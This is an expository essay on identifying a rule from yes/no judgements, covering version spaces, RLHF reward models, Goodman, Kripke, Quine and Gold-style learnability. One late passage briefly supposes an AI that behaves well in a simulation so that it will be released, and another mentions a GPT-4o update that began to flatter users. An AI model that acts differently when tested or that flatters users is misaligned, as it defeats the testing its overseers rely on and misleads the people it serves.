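# Identifying a target rule from yes/no judgements: underdetermination and the limits of learning from human feedback

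## The learning problem and a small worked example

Learning a rule from yes/no judgements is an old problem in philosophy and a standard one in computer science. A judge has a rule in mind but does not state it. A learner sees cases, hears "yes" or "no" for each, and tries to work out the rule well enough to sort cases the judge has not ruled on. A new employee whose manager approves some drafts and sends others back without comment is in roughly this position. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because companies train their models partly on such verdicts from users' thumbs-up buttons, paid raters and automatic checks.

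When a manager says "no" to a draft without giving a reason, it could mean the manager disliked its length, its tone or its conclusion. Several rules may fit a whole month of such answers and still give different answers for the next draft. How much the learner can conclude depends heavily on what it assumed beforehand, as an example with only eight cases shows.

### The terms

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) described the problem in terms of sets. The cases the judge accepts form an unknown subset of a universe of possible cases. The *target rule* is the rule the judge intends the learner to acquire, and a rule's *extension* is the set of cases it accepts. Two differently worded rules can have the same extension. For example, "accept even numbers" and "accept whole numbers that end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" accept the same numbers, so no yes/no judgement on any number can distinguish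 them.

The learner has a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it is prepared to consider. Each judgement gives it a *positive example*, which is a case the rule accepts, or a *negative example*, which is a case the rule rejects. In some settings the learner has no control over which cases it sees. In others it picks a case and asks whether the rule accepts it. Angluin calls this question a *membership query*, and the answer gives one bit of information. In Angluin's example, the target rule accepts two poker hands if the first beats the second. The learner asks about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer is no.

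The *version space* is the set of rules in the hypothesis class that fit every judgement received so far. *Underdetermination* occurs when several rules fit all the judgements but give different answers on other cases. A rule is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if a learner could in principle recover it from data of that kind, usually assuming an unlimited supply. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one fitting rule to another. The choice of hypothesis class is a severe form of inductive bias, because the learner can never select a rule outside the class.

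### Eight cases and 256 rules

Suppose a supervisor in a shop judges replies to customers' letters. Three yes/no features describe each case: whether the customer asked for a refund, whether the reply opens with a greeting, and whether the reply offers a refund. We write each case as three digits, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 110 is a case in which the customer asked for a refund and got a greeting but no refund. The three features give eight possible cases. A rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and a learner with no inductive bias has to consider all of them.

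The supervisor now judges four cases: 111 yes, 110 no, 011 no, 101 yes. Each verdict halves the version space, from 256 rules to 128, 64, 32 and then 16. The remaining 16 rules are all the ways of assigning yes or no to the four unjudged cases. For 100, where the customer asked for a refund and got neither greeting nor money, eight of these rules give yes and eight give no. The same is true of 000, 001 and 010. The learner has eliminated 240 rules but has no better basis for guessing about an unjudged case than it had before the first verdict.

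More verdicts do not change this. After seven verdicts, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth case. The learner can recover the extension only by asking about every case, which leaves none to predict.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. With n possible inputs and k possible outputs, if the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output. In the shop example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 4, so these counts are 16 and 8.

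Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example of the same size, in which a learner uses the temperature, colour and smell of a bowl of oatmeal to predict whether it will be tasty. Six of the eight kinds of bowl are labelled, and four rules fit those labels. Whatever method the learner uses, it gets both unseen bowls right under one of the four rules, one bowl right under two of them, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy on the unseen bowls is 50%, the same as random guessing.

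That average is somewhat suspect because it gives equal weight to every possible rule, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to grant this assumption. They keep a weaker claim, that for any procedure that takes in data and nothing else, there is some situation where it does badly and another procedure does well. This is still enough to show that a learner needs an inductive bias. The learner can't get this bias from past experience alone. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that guessing the next problem's rule from the rules of earlier problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies.

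### The same verdicts with 27 rules

Now let the learner assume that the supervisor's rule is an "and" rule. Such a rule requires each feature to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. (Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, *Classification (Categorization)*, arrive at 28 for the same kind of class because they include a rule that accepts nothing. The first "yes" removes it.)

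The "yes" to 111 removes every rule that requires some feature to be absent, which leaves 8 rules. Case 110 differs from 111 only in the missing refund, so the "no" means that the rule must require an offer of a refund, which leaves 4. Likewise, the "no" to 011 means that the rule must require the customer to have asked, which leaves 2. One of these requires a greeting and the other doesn't, and the "yes" to 101 rules out the one that does. The remaining rule is to approve the reply if the customer asked for a refund and the reply offers one. It rejects all four unjudged cases, so the learner now has a definite prediction for each.

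The supervisor gave exactly the same four answers as before. All the extra knowledge came from the learner's decision to ignore 229 rules, a decision for which the answers offered no support. (The learner was also a little lucky. Four yes/no answers can come out in only 16 patterns, so no four questions could single out every one of 27 rules.)

Suppose the decision was a mistake. The supervisor's real rule might be that a reply should offer a refund exactly when the customer asked for one. This rule agrees with all four verdicts but is not an "and" rule over the three features. It also accepts 000 and 010, the ordinary cases in which the customer requests no refund and the reply offers none. The learner predicts that the supervisor will reject both. Its version space has shrunk to a single rule that fits every judgement but is wrong about a quarter of all cases.

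Asking about 000 would reveal the problem. The only "and" rule that accepts both 111 and 000 is the one that accepts everything, and the "no" to 110 has already ruled it out, so a "yes" to 000 would leave the version space empty. But a learner with one candidate left has little reason to ask another question.

The outcome also depends on how the cases are described. If we replace the third feature with whether the offer matches the request, there are again 27 "and" rules. The table shows how many rules remain after each verdict under the three assumptions.

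| Verdict | All rules | "And" rules, original features | "And" rules, new third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 256 | 27 | 27 |
| 111 yes | 128 | 8 | 8 |
| 110 no | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| 011 no | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 101 yes | 16 | 1 | 2 |

The two rules that survive in the last column are the supervisor's real rule, which now takes a single feature to state, and the wrong rule from before. A preference for simple rules is therefore incomplete until the learner's vocabulary is specified, because a rule that is simple in one vocabulary may be complicated or impossible to express in another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the general point that a preference for simplicity is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that the choice of language is part of that assumption.

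Restricting the learner to a small class of functions does not guarantee correct predictions either. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and suppose that the learner has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function that returns its input unchanged fits these examples and maps 0 to 0, but a cubic that also fits them maps 0 to 9. Each belongs to a simple class of 361 functions. Learning theory gives reasons for choosing a small class, since a rule from a small class that fits the sample will probably fit new cases drawn in the same way, but it does not identify which small class contains the true function or one close to it.

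The kind of data matters too. If the supervisor sees only letters from customers who want refunds, "the customer asked and the reply offers" and "the reply offers exactly when the customer asked" always give the same answer, so no number of such letters makes the target rule identifiable. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, produced a similar effect in neural networks, with numerical answers in place of yes and no. A certain polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine curve between −π and π but diverges from it outside that range. A network trained on sine values inside the range had an error of 0.3% there and 155.9% outside. When the same design of network was given the sine and cosine of the input as its features, its error was 0.3% both inside and outside. The complaint about equal weights does not apply here, because the argument needs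 only two reasonable candidates that agree wherever the data lie.

### Where AI systems receive such judgements

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer collect strict yes/no judgements, each a single verdict on a single case with no reason given. Automatic checks, or *verifiers*, also produce such judgements when they test whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training with verifiable rewards, in which the model receives a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

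Much of the human data instead comes from raters who see two answers and pick the better one. The judgement is still binary, but it compares two answers. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, which may all be wrong. In the shop, a supervisor who has to choose between 110 and 011 will pick one, although both deserve rejection. Given 111 and 101, the supervisor may choose by the greeting, although both replies are acceptable and the rule ignores greetings. A learner that treated these choices as approvals and rejections would count an unacceptable reply as approved in the first case and an acceptable one as rejected in the second.

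Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that it earns a higher score. The score comes from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to outcomes or steps. A programmer can write a reward function for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for helpful answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) therefore learns the function from people's judgements. Engineers collect the judgements, train a network called a *reward model* to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

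The usual reward model, in Lambert's account, gives every answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training on comparisons widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people choose the first answer about 73% of the time, and so do scores of −5 and −6. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone never fix a level above which an answer is acceptable. Labels of "correct" and "incorrect" do give information about that level, because a reward model trained on them estimates the probability that a given answer is correct, which can be interpreted without a second answer.

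Either way, the language model soon writes answers that no person has rated. These correspond to the blank cases in the shop, and their scores depend on the reward model's inductive bias as well as on the ratings.

### Enough, well chosen, and faithful to the intention

A learner can end up with the wrong rule because it had too few judgements, because they covered the wrong cases, or because they did not match what the judge intended. More data of the same kind fixes only the first problem. The learner that considered all 256 rules had too few judgements, and needed eight to identify the rule.

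The choice of cases can matter as much as their number. Suppose the candidates are the 27 "and" rules over the original features and the target is "the customer asked and the reply offers", but the supervisor judges 000, 001, 010 and 100 instead of the earlier four cases. All four answers are no, and seven rules fit them instead of one. People often choose cases poorly. In the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, many people mainly try number triples that fit the rule they already suspect.

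Judgements can fail to reflect the rater's intention even when the cases are well chosen. Lambert describes human ratings as an indirect measure of the target reward and lists biases that affect them, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting and agreement with the rater's own opinions. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model began to flatter users, and thumbs-up data was among the suspected causes.

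In the shop example, one mistaken judgement is enough to mislead the learner. Suppose the supervisor skims 110, notices the friendly greeting and says yes. With the other three answers unchanged, exactly one "and" rule fits: approve whenever the customer asked for a refund, whatever the reply offers. It fits as perfectly as before, when all the answers were correct. A fifth judgement might expose the problem, since a correct "no" to 100 would leave no "and" rule that fits. But a rule class that is too narrow can also leave the version space empty, so the learner could not tell from the five answers whether to distrust its own assumptions or the supervisor.

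## Philosophical arguments that finite judgements do not fix a rule

The shop had only eight possible cases, so a supervisor could have judged them all. Most rules that people care about cover an unlimited number of cases, so nobody can judge every one. Twentieth-century philosophers produced the standard arguments about such rules. Nelson Goodman doubted that past cases favour one continuation over another. Saul Kripke asked whether any fact makes it true that a person was following one rule rather than another. W. V. O. Quine argued that a speaker's assent and dissent never settle a unique translation. Later writers, including some who write about AI, often treat these doubts as one, but some matter much less than others to a learner who only has to predict the next verdict.

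### Goodman's grue

Goodman's example, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns the colour of emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. (Nothing has to change colour to be grue.) Every emerald examined so far is green, and is also grue because t has not arrived. These emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined after t.

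An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. Goodman replied by defining "bleen" in the same way as "grue", but with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker it is "green" whose definition mentions a date. In the shop example, a preference for simple rules depended on the learner's vocabulary. Goodman's symmetry makes this dependence hard to avoid, because any purely formal test that favours "green" in English will favour "grue" in the other language.

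The shop example also allows grue-like rules. Suppose the learner has verdicts on all eight cases, which is enough to identify the rule if only the original three features matter. If the rule can also depend on whether a letter is dated before or after 1 January, there are 16 cases and 65,536 possible rules. Eight verdicts from before 1 January leave 256 of these rules, one for each way of treating the later letters, which is as many as there were before the learner had any verdicts.

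Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. A word is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another word with the same extension, to generalise from examined cases to unexamined ones. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman preferred the one with the better-entrenched words. This favours "green", which people have long used to generalise, over "grue", which they have almost never used that way.

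Entrenchment seems right as a description of how people generalise. It is weaker as a justification, because a community of grue-speakers would have an equally long record of using "grue", and the colour of emeralds does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. In learning from feedback, however, the target rule is one that a person has in mind, and people mostly think in the words they use. Supervisors talk about refunds and greetings, and never about replies that are good until 1 January and bad afterwards, which is evidence about the rule a particular supervisor holds. Entrenchment is therefore a better answer for learning from human judges than for Goodman's original problem. It requires a learner that shares the judges' vocabulary, which language models partly pick up from human text before anyone rates their answers. It does not help when both candidate rules use well-entrenched terms, such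 as "accurate" and "sounds confident".

### Kripke's quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt on the kind of assumption Goodman made when he took it for granted that "green" means green. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and many philosophers treat it as the work of an imaginary third author.

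Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now works out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past this person used "plus" to mean a different function, quus, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, states as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. If they meant quus by "plus", they must answer 5 to keep using the word as before.

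Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about the person's past should make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. If the person still can't identify what made them mean addition, the natural conclusion is that nothing did. This is why most commentators separate the argument from ordinary doubt about knowledge. One can test the grue hypothesis by waiting until t and looking at an emerald, but no answer the person gives tomorrow can settle whether they meant quus yesterday.

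Citing the instructions one learned at school doesn't help. Suppose the person says that adding means counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, as a word for a procedure that matches counting on all the heaps so far but may differ on others. Kripke also considered and rejected other candidates, including a mental image, a special feeling of meaning addition, and the greater simplicity of the addition hypothesis.

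The most widely defended candidate is a *disposition*, meaning what a person would do in given circumstances, even if they never arise. On this view, to mean addition is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Dispositions cover far more cases than a person has actually answered, so they seem to supply what the sceptic left out. Kripke had several objections. Human dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and if meaning were disposition, every regular mistake would count as a correct answer. Finally, meaning is supposed to determine what a person ought to say, and a disposition determines only what they will say. Philosophers still disagree about this last point. Many accept that words have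 conditions of correct use but deny that meaning by itself creates obligations.

Defenders reply that the relevant disposition is how the person would answer under ideal conditions, such as unlimited memory and attention. It is difficult to describe those conditions without assuming that the right answers are sums.

In the shop, the supervisor could easily have a disposition for each of the eight cases, so the finite reach of dispositions is no problem. The problem of mistakes remains. Suppose friendly greetings always charm this supervisor into approving 110. If the target rule is whatever the supervisor would say, then the rule accepts 110 and the approval was correct. Calling some human ratings mistaken therefore requires a standard other than the rater's immediate reaction. One possible standard is what the rater would say after a careful second look. This is also an idealisation, but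 a modest one that an experimenter can partly check by giving raters more time.

David Lewis proposed another solution in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). In Lewis's view, some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. The first kind are more *natural*, and this is an objective fact that does not depend on language. When a speaker's use of a word fits several candidate meanings, the word means the most natural one, so "plus" means addition rather than quaddition and "green" means green rather than grue. Naturalness is a fact that the sceptic missed by considering only facts about the speaker, and it also breaks Goodman's symmetry between green and grue. The proposal requires an objective ranking of properties, which many philosophers do not accept.

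For rules like the supervisor's, the ranking is probably too coarse. Lewis took the perfectly natural properties to be roughly those of fundamental physics, and ranked other properties by the length of the chain of definitions connecting them to these. For refunds and greetings, any such chain is very long. Naturalness might exclude a rule that reverses on 1 January, but it is hard to see how it could rank one of the two serious candidates, "the customer asked and the reply offers", above the other, "the reply offers exactly when the customer asked".

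Kripke stopped looking for the missing fact and instead described when people say that someone means addition. They say it of a child whose answers agree often enough with theirs, and they correct a child who answers 5. On this account, correctness depends on a community, and a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule correctly or incorrectly.

This gives a sensible account of how people use the word "mistake", but it only moves the sceptic's problem from the speaker to the community, which has also done a finite number of sums. Wright (1984) accepted, at least as a framework for reading Wittgenstein, that communal practice supports a "thinner" notion of correctness. But the community does no better than the lone speaker at fixing a meaning that settles new cases in advance. A living community can at least give a verdict when a disputed case comes up. This gives a learner a useful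 judgement where one was missing, but it is not the same as finding a rule that already covered the case.

### Quine's gavagai

Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a hypothetical linguist working on an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist can't check this translation just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". Speakers volunteer only one sentence at a time, so the linguist may never hear both "animal" and "rabbit" said about the same scene, and can't tell that a speaker who said "rabbit" would also have accepted "animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees. These questions are membership queries in Angluin's sense. The linguist also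 has to work out which words mean "yes" and "no". If the speaker answers sometimes "evet" and sometimes "yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own statements back to them, and the word they usually answer with is probably "yes".

With enough questions, the linguist can establish that speakers assent to "Gavagai?" in the situations where English speakers would assent to "Rabbit?". Quine regarded this as ordinary induction, in which the conclusion is uncertain but there is a fact about whether it is correct. But this does not establish that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and brief stages in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the phrase translated as "is the same as" could instead mean "is a stage of the same animal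 as", and then the answers would fit rabbit stages equally well. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything speakers say or are disposed to say, yet contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the result as a denial that there is any fact of the matter about which translation is correct.

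Practising linguists assume that a short, common word names a conspicuous whole thing and not its parts. Quine accepted this as a working habit but denied that it was a discovery about the speakers. Critics can reasonably answer that people share much of their psychology, and that it would be surprising to find a language with a short word for rabbit stages and none for rabbits. This makes "rabbit" the more likely translation if there is a fact about which translation is correct, but Quine and his critics disagree about whether there is one.

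A learner who only has to predict the speaker's answers doesn't need to choose between the rival manuals, because they all predict the same answer to every "Gavagai?" the linguist could ask. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist to an image classifier that confused wolves with snow because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. The comparison is loose because the classifier's problem was badly chosen cases. One photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish a rule for wolves from a rule for snow, whereas Quine argued that no further question could distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages.

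### Rules that agree on every case

In a standard philosophical example, every animal with a heart is assumed to have kidneys, and vice versa. A judge could then classify every animal that has ever lived without revealing which of the two properties they were checking. These judgements fix an extension, the set of animals that receive a "yes", but "has a heart" and "has kidneys" share that extension while meaning different things.

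Imagined cases can sometimes separate such rules. If a judge is willing to consider an engineered animal with a heart and no kidneys, the verdict will show which rule the judge is using. Quine has a similar example with an American coin that had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" apply to the same coins. A beginner and an expert both know this, and their verdicts on genuine coins have always agreed. But if someone shows them a coin with the head and a different design on the back, the beginner may decide that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert decides that the coin is a fake.

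Other pairs of rules can't be separated even by imagined cases. In ordinary plane geometry, a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so no possible triangle fits the rule "has equal sides" but not the rule "has equal angles". The rules differ in how a judge reaches the verdict, and perhaps in the mistakes the judge makes when measuring sides with a ruler or angles with a protractor.

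Whether this matters depends on what the learner does with the rule. Someone sorting existing animals can use either the heart rule or the kidney rule without error. But a person who builds new animals, and is rewarded for each one the judge accepts and for using fewer parts, will soon produce some that have one organ without the other. A language model trained on human ratings is closer to the builder, because it writes new answers and training pushes it towards whatever scores well.

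### Uses of the arguments in AI research

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) apply Wittgenstein's later philosophy to the alignment problem, which they define as machines responding to instructions in ways people did not expect. They argue that people continue rules in similar ways because they share psychology, social groups and culture, while machines follow symbols without this background. As one remedy, they propose that trainers tell the machine whether each action was satisfactory but give no reasons, since a reason is another instruction the machine could misread. The machine would also receive psychological, social and cultural information about each trainer and learn how it relates to that trainer's verdicts.

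Information about trainers could help explain why two of them disagree, although it also multiplies the possible cases, as the date did in the shop. The advice to withhold reasons is harder to defend. The supervisor's four verdicts left 16 rules. If the supervisor adds that greetings make no difference, only two remain: "the customer asked and the reply offers" and "the reply offers exactly when the customer asked". A fifth verdict would instead leave at least eight. The learner might misunderstand the word "greeting", but that small risk doesn't justify giving up so much information.

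Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya are more persuasive about unforeseen situations. In one of their examples, a chess tournament allows each player a minute per move, and a player accidentally knocks over some pieces and spends time putting them back. The organisers may have no answer to whether that time counts until they decide on one. A learner can't recover the judge's rule for such a case, because the judge doesn't have one yet. They also hold that machines, unlike people, cannot reassess a rule when the context changes. That claim fits hand-written programs better than language models, which learn a lot about human customs from text.

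Kripke's argument has led to experiments. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat a model's training data as its finite history of use. They argue that a good score on new test questions doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule, because it only adds to that history. They also argue that correction by a community doesn't solve this problem for the usual tests, because people keep correcting a speaker, while a test compares a model's answers with a fixed list of past verdicts.

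In their addition experiments, they trained models on numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and method | Longest training numbers | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, plain text | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
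| GPT-2 small, special number encoder and decoder | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

In the last row, marking which digits line up in columns raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third, even though the marks contain no information about how to add or carry. Barman and colleagues attribute the gain to an inductive bias that constrains how the model generalises from its finite examples. We would expect this from the shop example, which shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

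Barman and colleagues go too far when they read the collapse on longer numbers as what the plus/quus problem predicts. Kripke's sceptical argument does not predict failure. A model that added 100-digit numbers perfectly would face the same objection, because its answers would also fit a version of quus that departs from addition at 101 digits. A wrong answer also does not show that a model follows some other rule, since people who lose track of a long sum in their heads still mean addition. Barman and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they say that longer numbers test both the ability to represent the number and the ability to carry out the procedure.

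Their tests of abstraction are meant to examine the rule more directly. In one example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. Across 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% of the new problems right when it solved them directly, and Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%. The similar scores for direct solutions therefore hid a substantial difference in the models' ability to write and apply a general formula. With much larger numbers, however, Qwen3-32B got only 90 of 191 problems right even though its formula was correct in all of them, so its errors on the other 101 came from applying the formula.

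Another test gave models an explicit step-by-step procedure for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. Training that uses a pass/fail check of the final answer would approve all 90. The other 66 answers were not necessarily luck, since the model may have used a different method that gives the same sums. The experiments covered only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Barman and colleagues expect that tools or stronger training could extend the range further. The results are therefore better evidence about what can be inferred from a correct answer than about what AI systems in general can do.

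### No unique rule and no reliable behaviour

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has drawn a much stronger conclusion, that reliable alignment of large language models is provably impossible. His argument resembles Goodman's but is about models instead of emeralds. However many tests a model passes, infinitely many functions fit the results. Some of these functions would produce good behaviour in every test but bad behaviour under some later condition that nobody tried. Researchers can't tell from the tests which function the model has learned. Arvan concludes that they can therefore never reliably ensure that it will behave as they want.

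The premises about functions are true, but the conclusion also requires the premise that behaviour is reliable only if the evidence excludes every bad alternative. That standard would make pocket calculators and airline pilots unreliable too, because a calculator that has passed every test so far might compute quus. People normally call something reliable if it rarely fails in the conditions where they use it, and finite tests can support that claim. Suppose a system handles 3,000 randomly drawn cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of this happening would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a tester can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Infinitely many rules still fit the record, but a rule that often went wrong in such cases would probably have produced at least one failure.

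Evidence can also come from proofs as well as tests. An engineer who designs an adding circuit can prove, without testing every input, that the design gives the right sum for every input it accepts. The proof is useful for ordinary addition even though, as Kripke would point out, a physical machine can break down and its designer has to mean something by "sum". Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model behaves as people intend, but that is a limit of current engineering and does not follow from the fact that other functions fit the tests.

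The calculation does require the test cases to come from the same source as the cases in use. The addition models did well on numbers of the length they had trained on, where this condition held, and failed where it did not. Even a low failure rate may be too high if a single failure would be a disaster. The calculation is also useless if a system can recognise a test. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya open their paper with an imaginary AI that behaves properly in a simulation so that its developers will release it. Passing 3,000 tests would reveal nothing about how such a system would behave after release, and Arvan's pessimism is persuasive in this case. But whether a particular model is like this depends on how training shaped it, not on the number of functions that fit its test record, which is infinite either way.

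## Mathematical results on learning a rule from labelled examples

Several rules fit any finite record of verdicts, but a learner that keeps receiving verdicts might still eventually settle on the right one. E. Mark Gold formalized this idea in a 1967 paper, "Language identification in the limit". Gold was partly interested in how children learn to speak, but in the model a language is only a set of strings, so the results apply to any rule that accepts some cases and rejects the rest. Later researchers asked how many verdicts a learner needs, and since 2024 several groups have used Gold's model to study language models.

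### Learning eventually

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's model. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples, one at a time, and after each one names a rule from its hypothesis class. It succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, it names the correct rule and never changes its answer again. Gold considered two kinds of data. A *text* contains only positive examples and includes every case the rule accepts, in any order and with any repeats. An *informant* includes every possible case, each labelled yes or no. A class is *identifiable in the limit* if a single learner succeeds on every rule in it, whatever the order of the examples.

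Positive examples alone are often not enough. Number the cases 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the class that contains "accept everything" together with every rule that accepts only a finite list of cases. An opponent can defeat any learner by choosing the examples like this:

1. Show case 1 over and over. This is a proper text for the rule "accept only 1", so a successful learner must name that rule at some point.
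2. When it does, show case 2 over and over. The examples now fit "accept only 1 and 2", so the learner must eventually name that rule.
3. Carry on with 3, 4 and so on, each time waiting until the learner names the rule that accepts exactly the cases shown so far.

If the learner ever fails to switch, the opponent repeats the same case forever and the learner has failed on a finite rule. If the learner always switches, the examples eventually include every case, so they form a text for "accept everything" on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often. The argument holds regardless of the learner's computing power, and it needs only a chain of ever-wider rules and the rule that combines them all. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) states the theorem for a chain of this kind.

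Learning from positive examples alone is difficult because they cannot show that a guess is too broad. If the learner guesses "accept everything" when the rule accepts only the numbers 1 to 10, no positive example will contradict the guess.

Negative examples remove this difficulty for any *countable* class, meaning one whose rules can be put in a numbered list. The class of all rules that a person could write down in English or in a programming language is countable. The learner always names the first rule on the list that fits all the labels so far. Suppose the target is 50th. Each earlier rule with a different extension differs from the target on some case, and the rule is eliminated when an informant eventually shows that case. Once all of these rules are eliminated, the learner always names the 50th rule (or an earlier rule with the same extension, which is just as good). This works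 for any ordering of the list, though the order affects how long it takes.

### Never knowing that learning is over

The learner in this proof ends up with the right rule but cannot tell when it has. Suppose the candidates are "accept everything" and, for each case, "accept everything except this one". After a million positive examples, the learner guesses "accept everything" and may well be right, but the next label could prove it wrong.

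Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, examined when a learner can know that it is safe to stop. The learner must supply an infinite set of accepted cases and eventually certify that every rule still in the version space accepts the whole set, which is easier than naming the rule. If each candidate rule rejects exactly one case, positive examples never allow a certificate, because any unseen case might be the exception. Membership queries do, because a "no" reveals the exception. But if the class also includes "accept everything" and that rule is the target, every query gets a "yes", and any case the learner has not asked about could still be the exception.

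Mansouri and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A learner can certify a class with queries exactly when, for each rule in the class, some finite set of positive and negative examples leaves only rules that share infinitely many accepted cases. They also find classes that a learner can identify from positive examples alone but cannot certify even with queries.

### Angluin's condition

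Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. Each rule in the class must have a finite set of accepted cases, called a *tell-tale*, such that no strictly narrower rule in the class accepts all of them. In symbols, each rule L must have a finite set T ⊆ L for which no rule L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L. A learner that has seen the tell-tale can safely guess that rule. If the guess is wrong, the target is not a narrower rule, so it accepts some case that the guess rejects, and the learner will eventually see that case.

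One example is the family of rules "accept the multiples of 1", "accept the multiples of 2" and so on. The tell-tale for the multiples of 6 is the number 6 alone, because the rules that accept 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is strictly narrower than the multiples of 6. The learner can therefore guess the multiples of the largest number that divides every example it has seen. After seeing 12 and 24, it guesses the multiples of 12. If it then sees 18, it switches to the multiples of 6.

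"Accept everything" has no tell-tale when the class also contains every finite rule, because for any finite set of cases, some narrower rule accepts exactly those cases. Ordinary-looking classes can have the same problem. One contains "accept every whole number" and, for each whole number a, including negative ones, "accept every whole number from a upwards". Any finite set of numbers has a smallest member, and the rule that starts there accepts the whole set but is narrower than "accept every whole number". *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a larger class of this sort, made of arithmetic progressions, to explain why identification fails.

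### How many questions a learner needs

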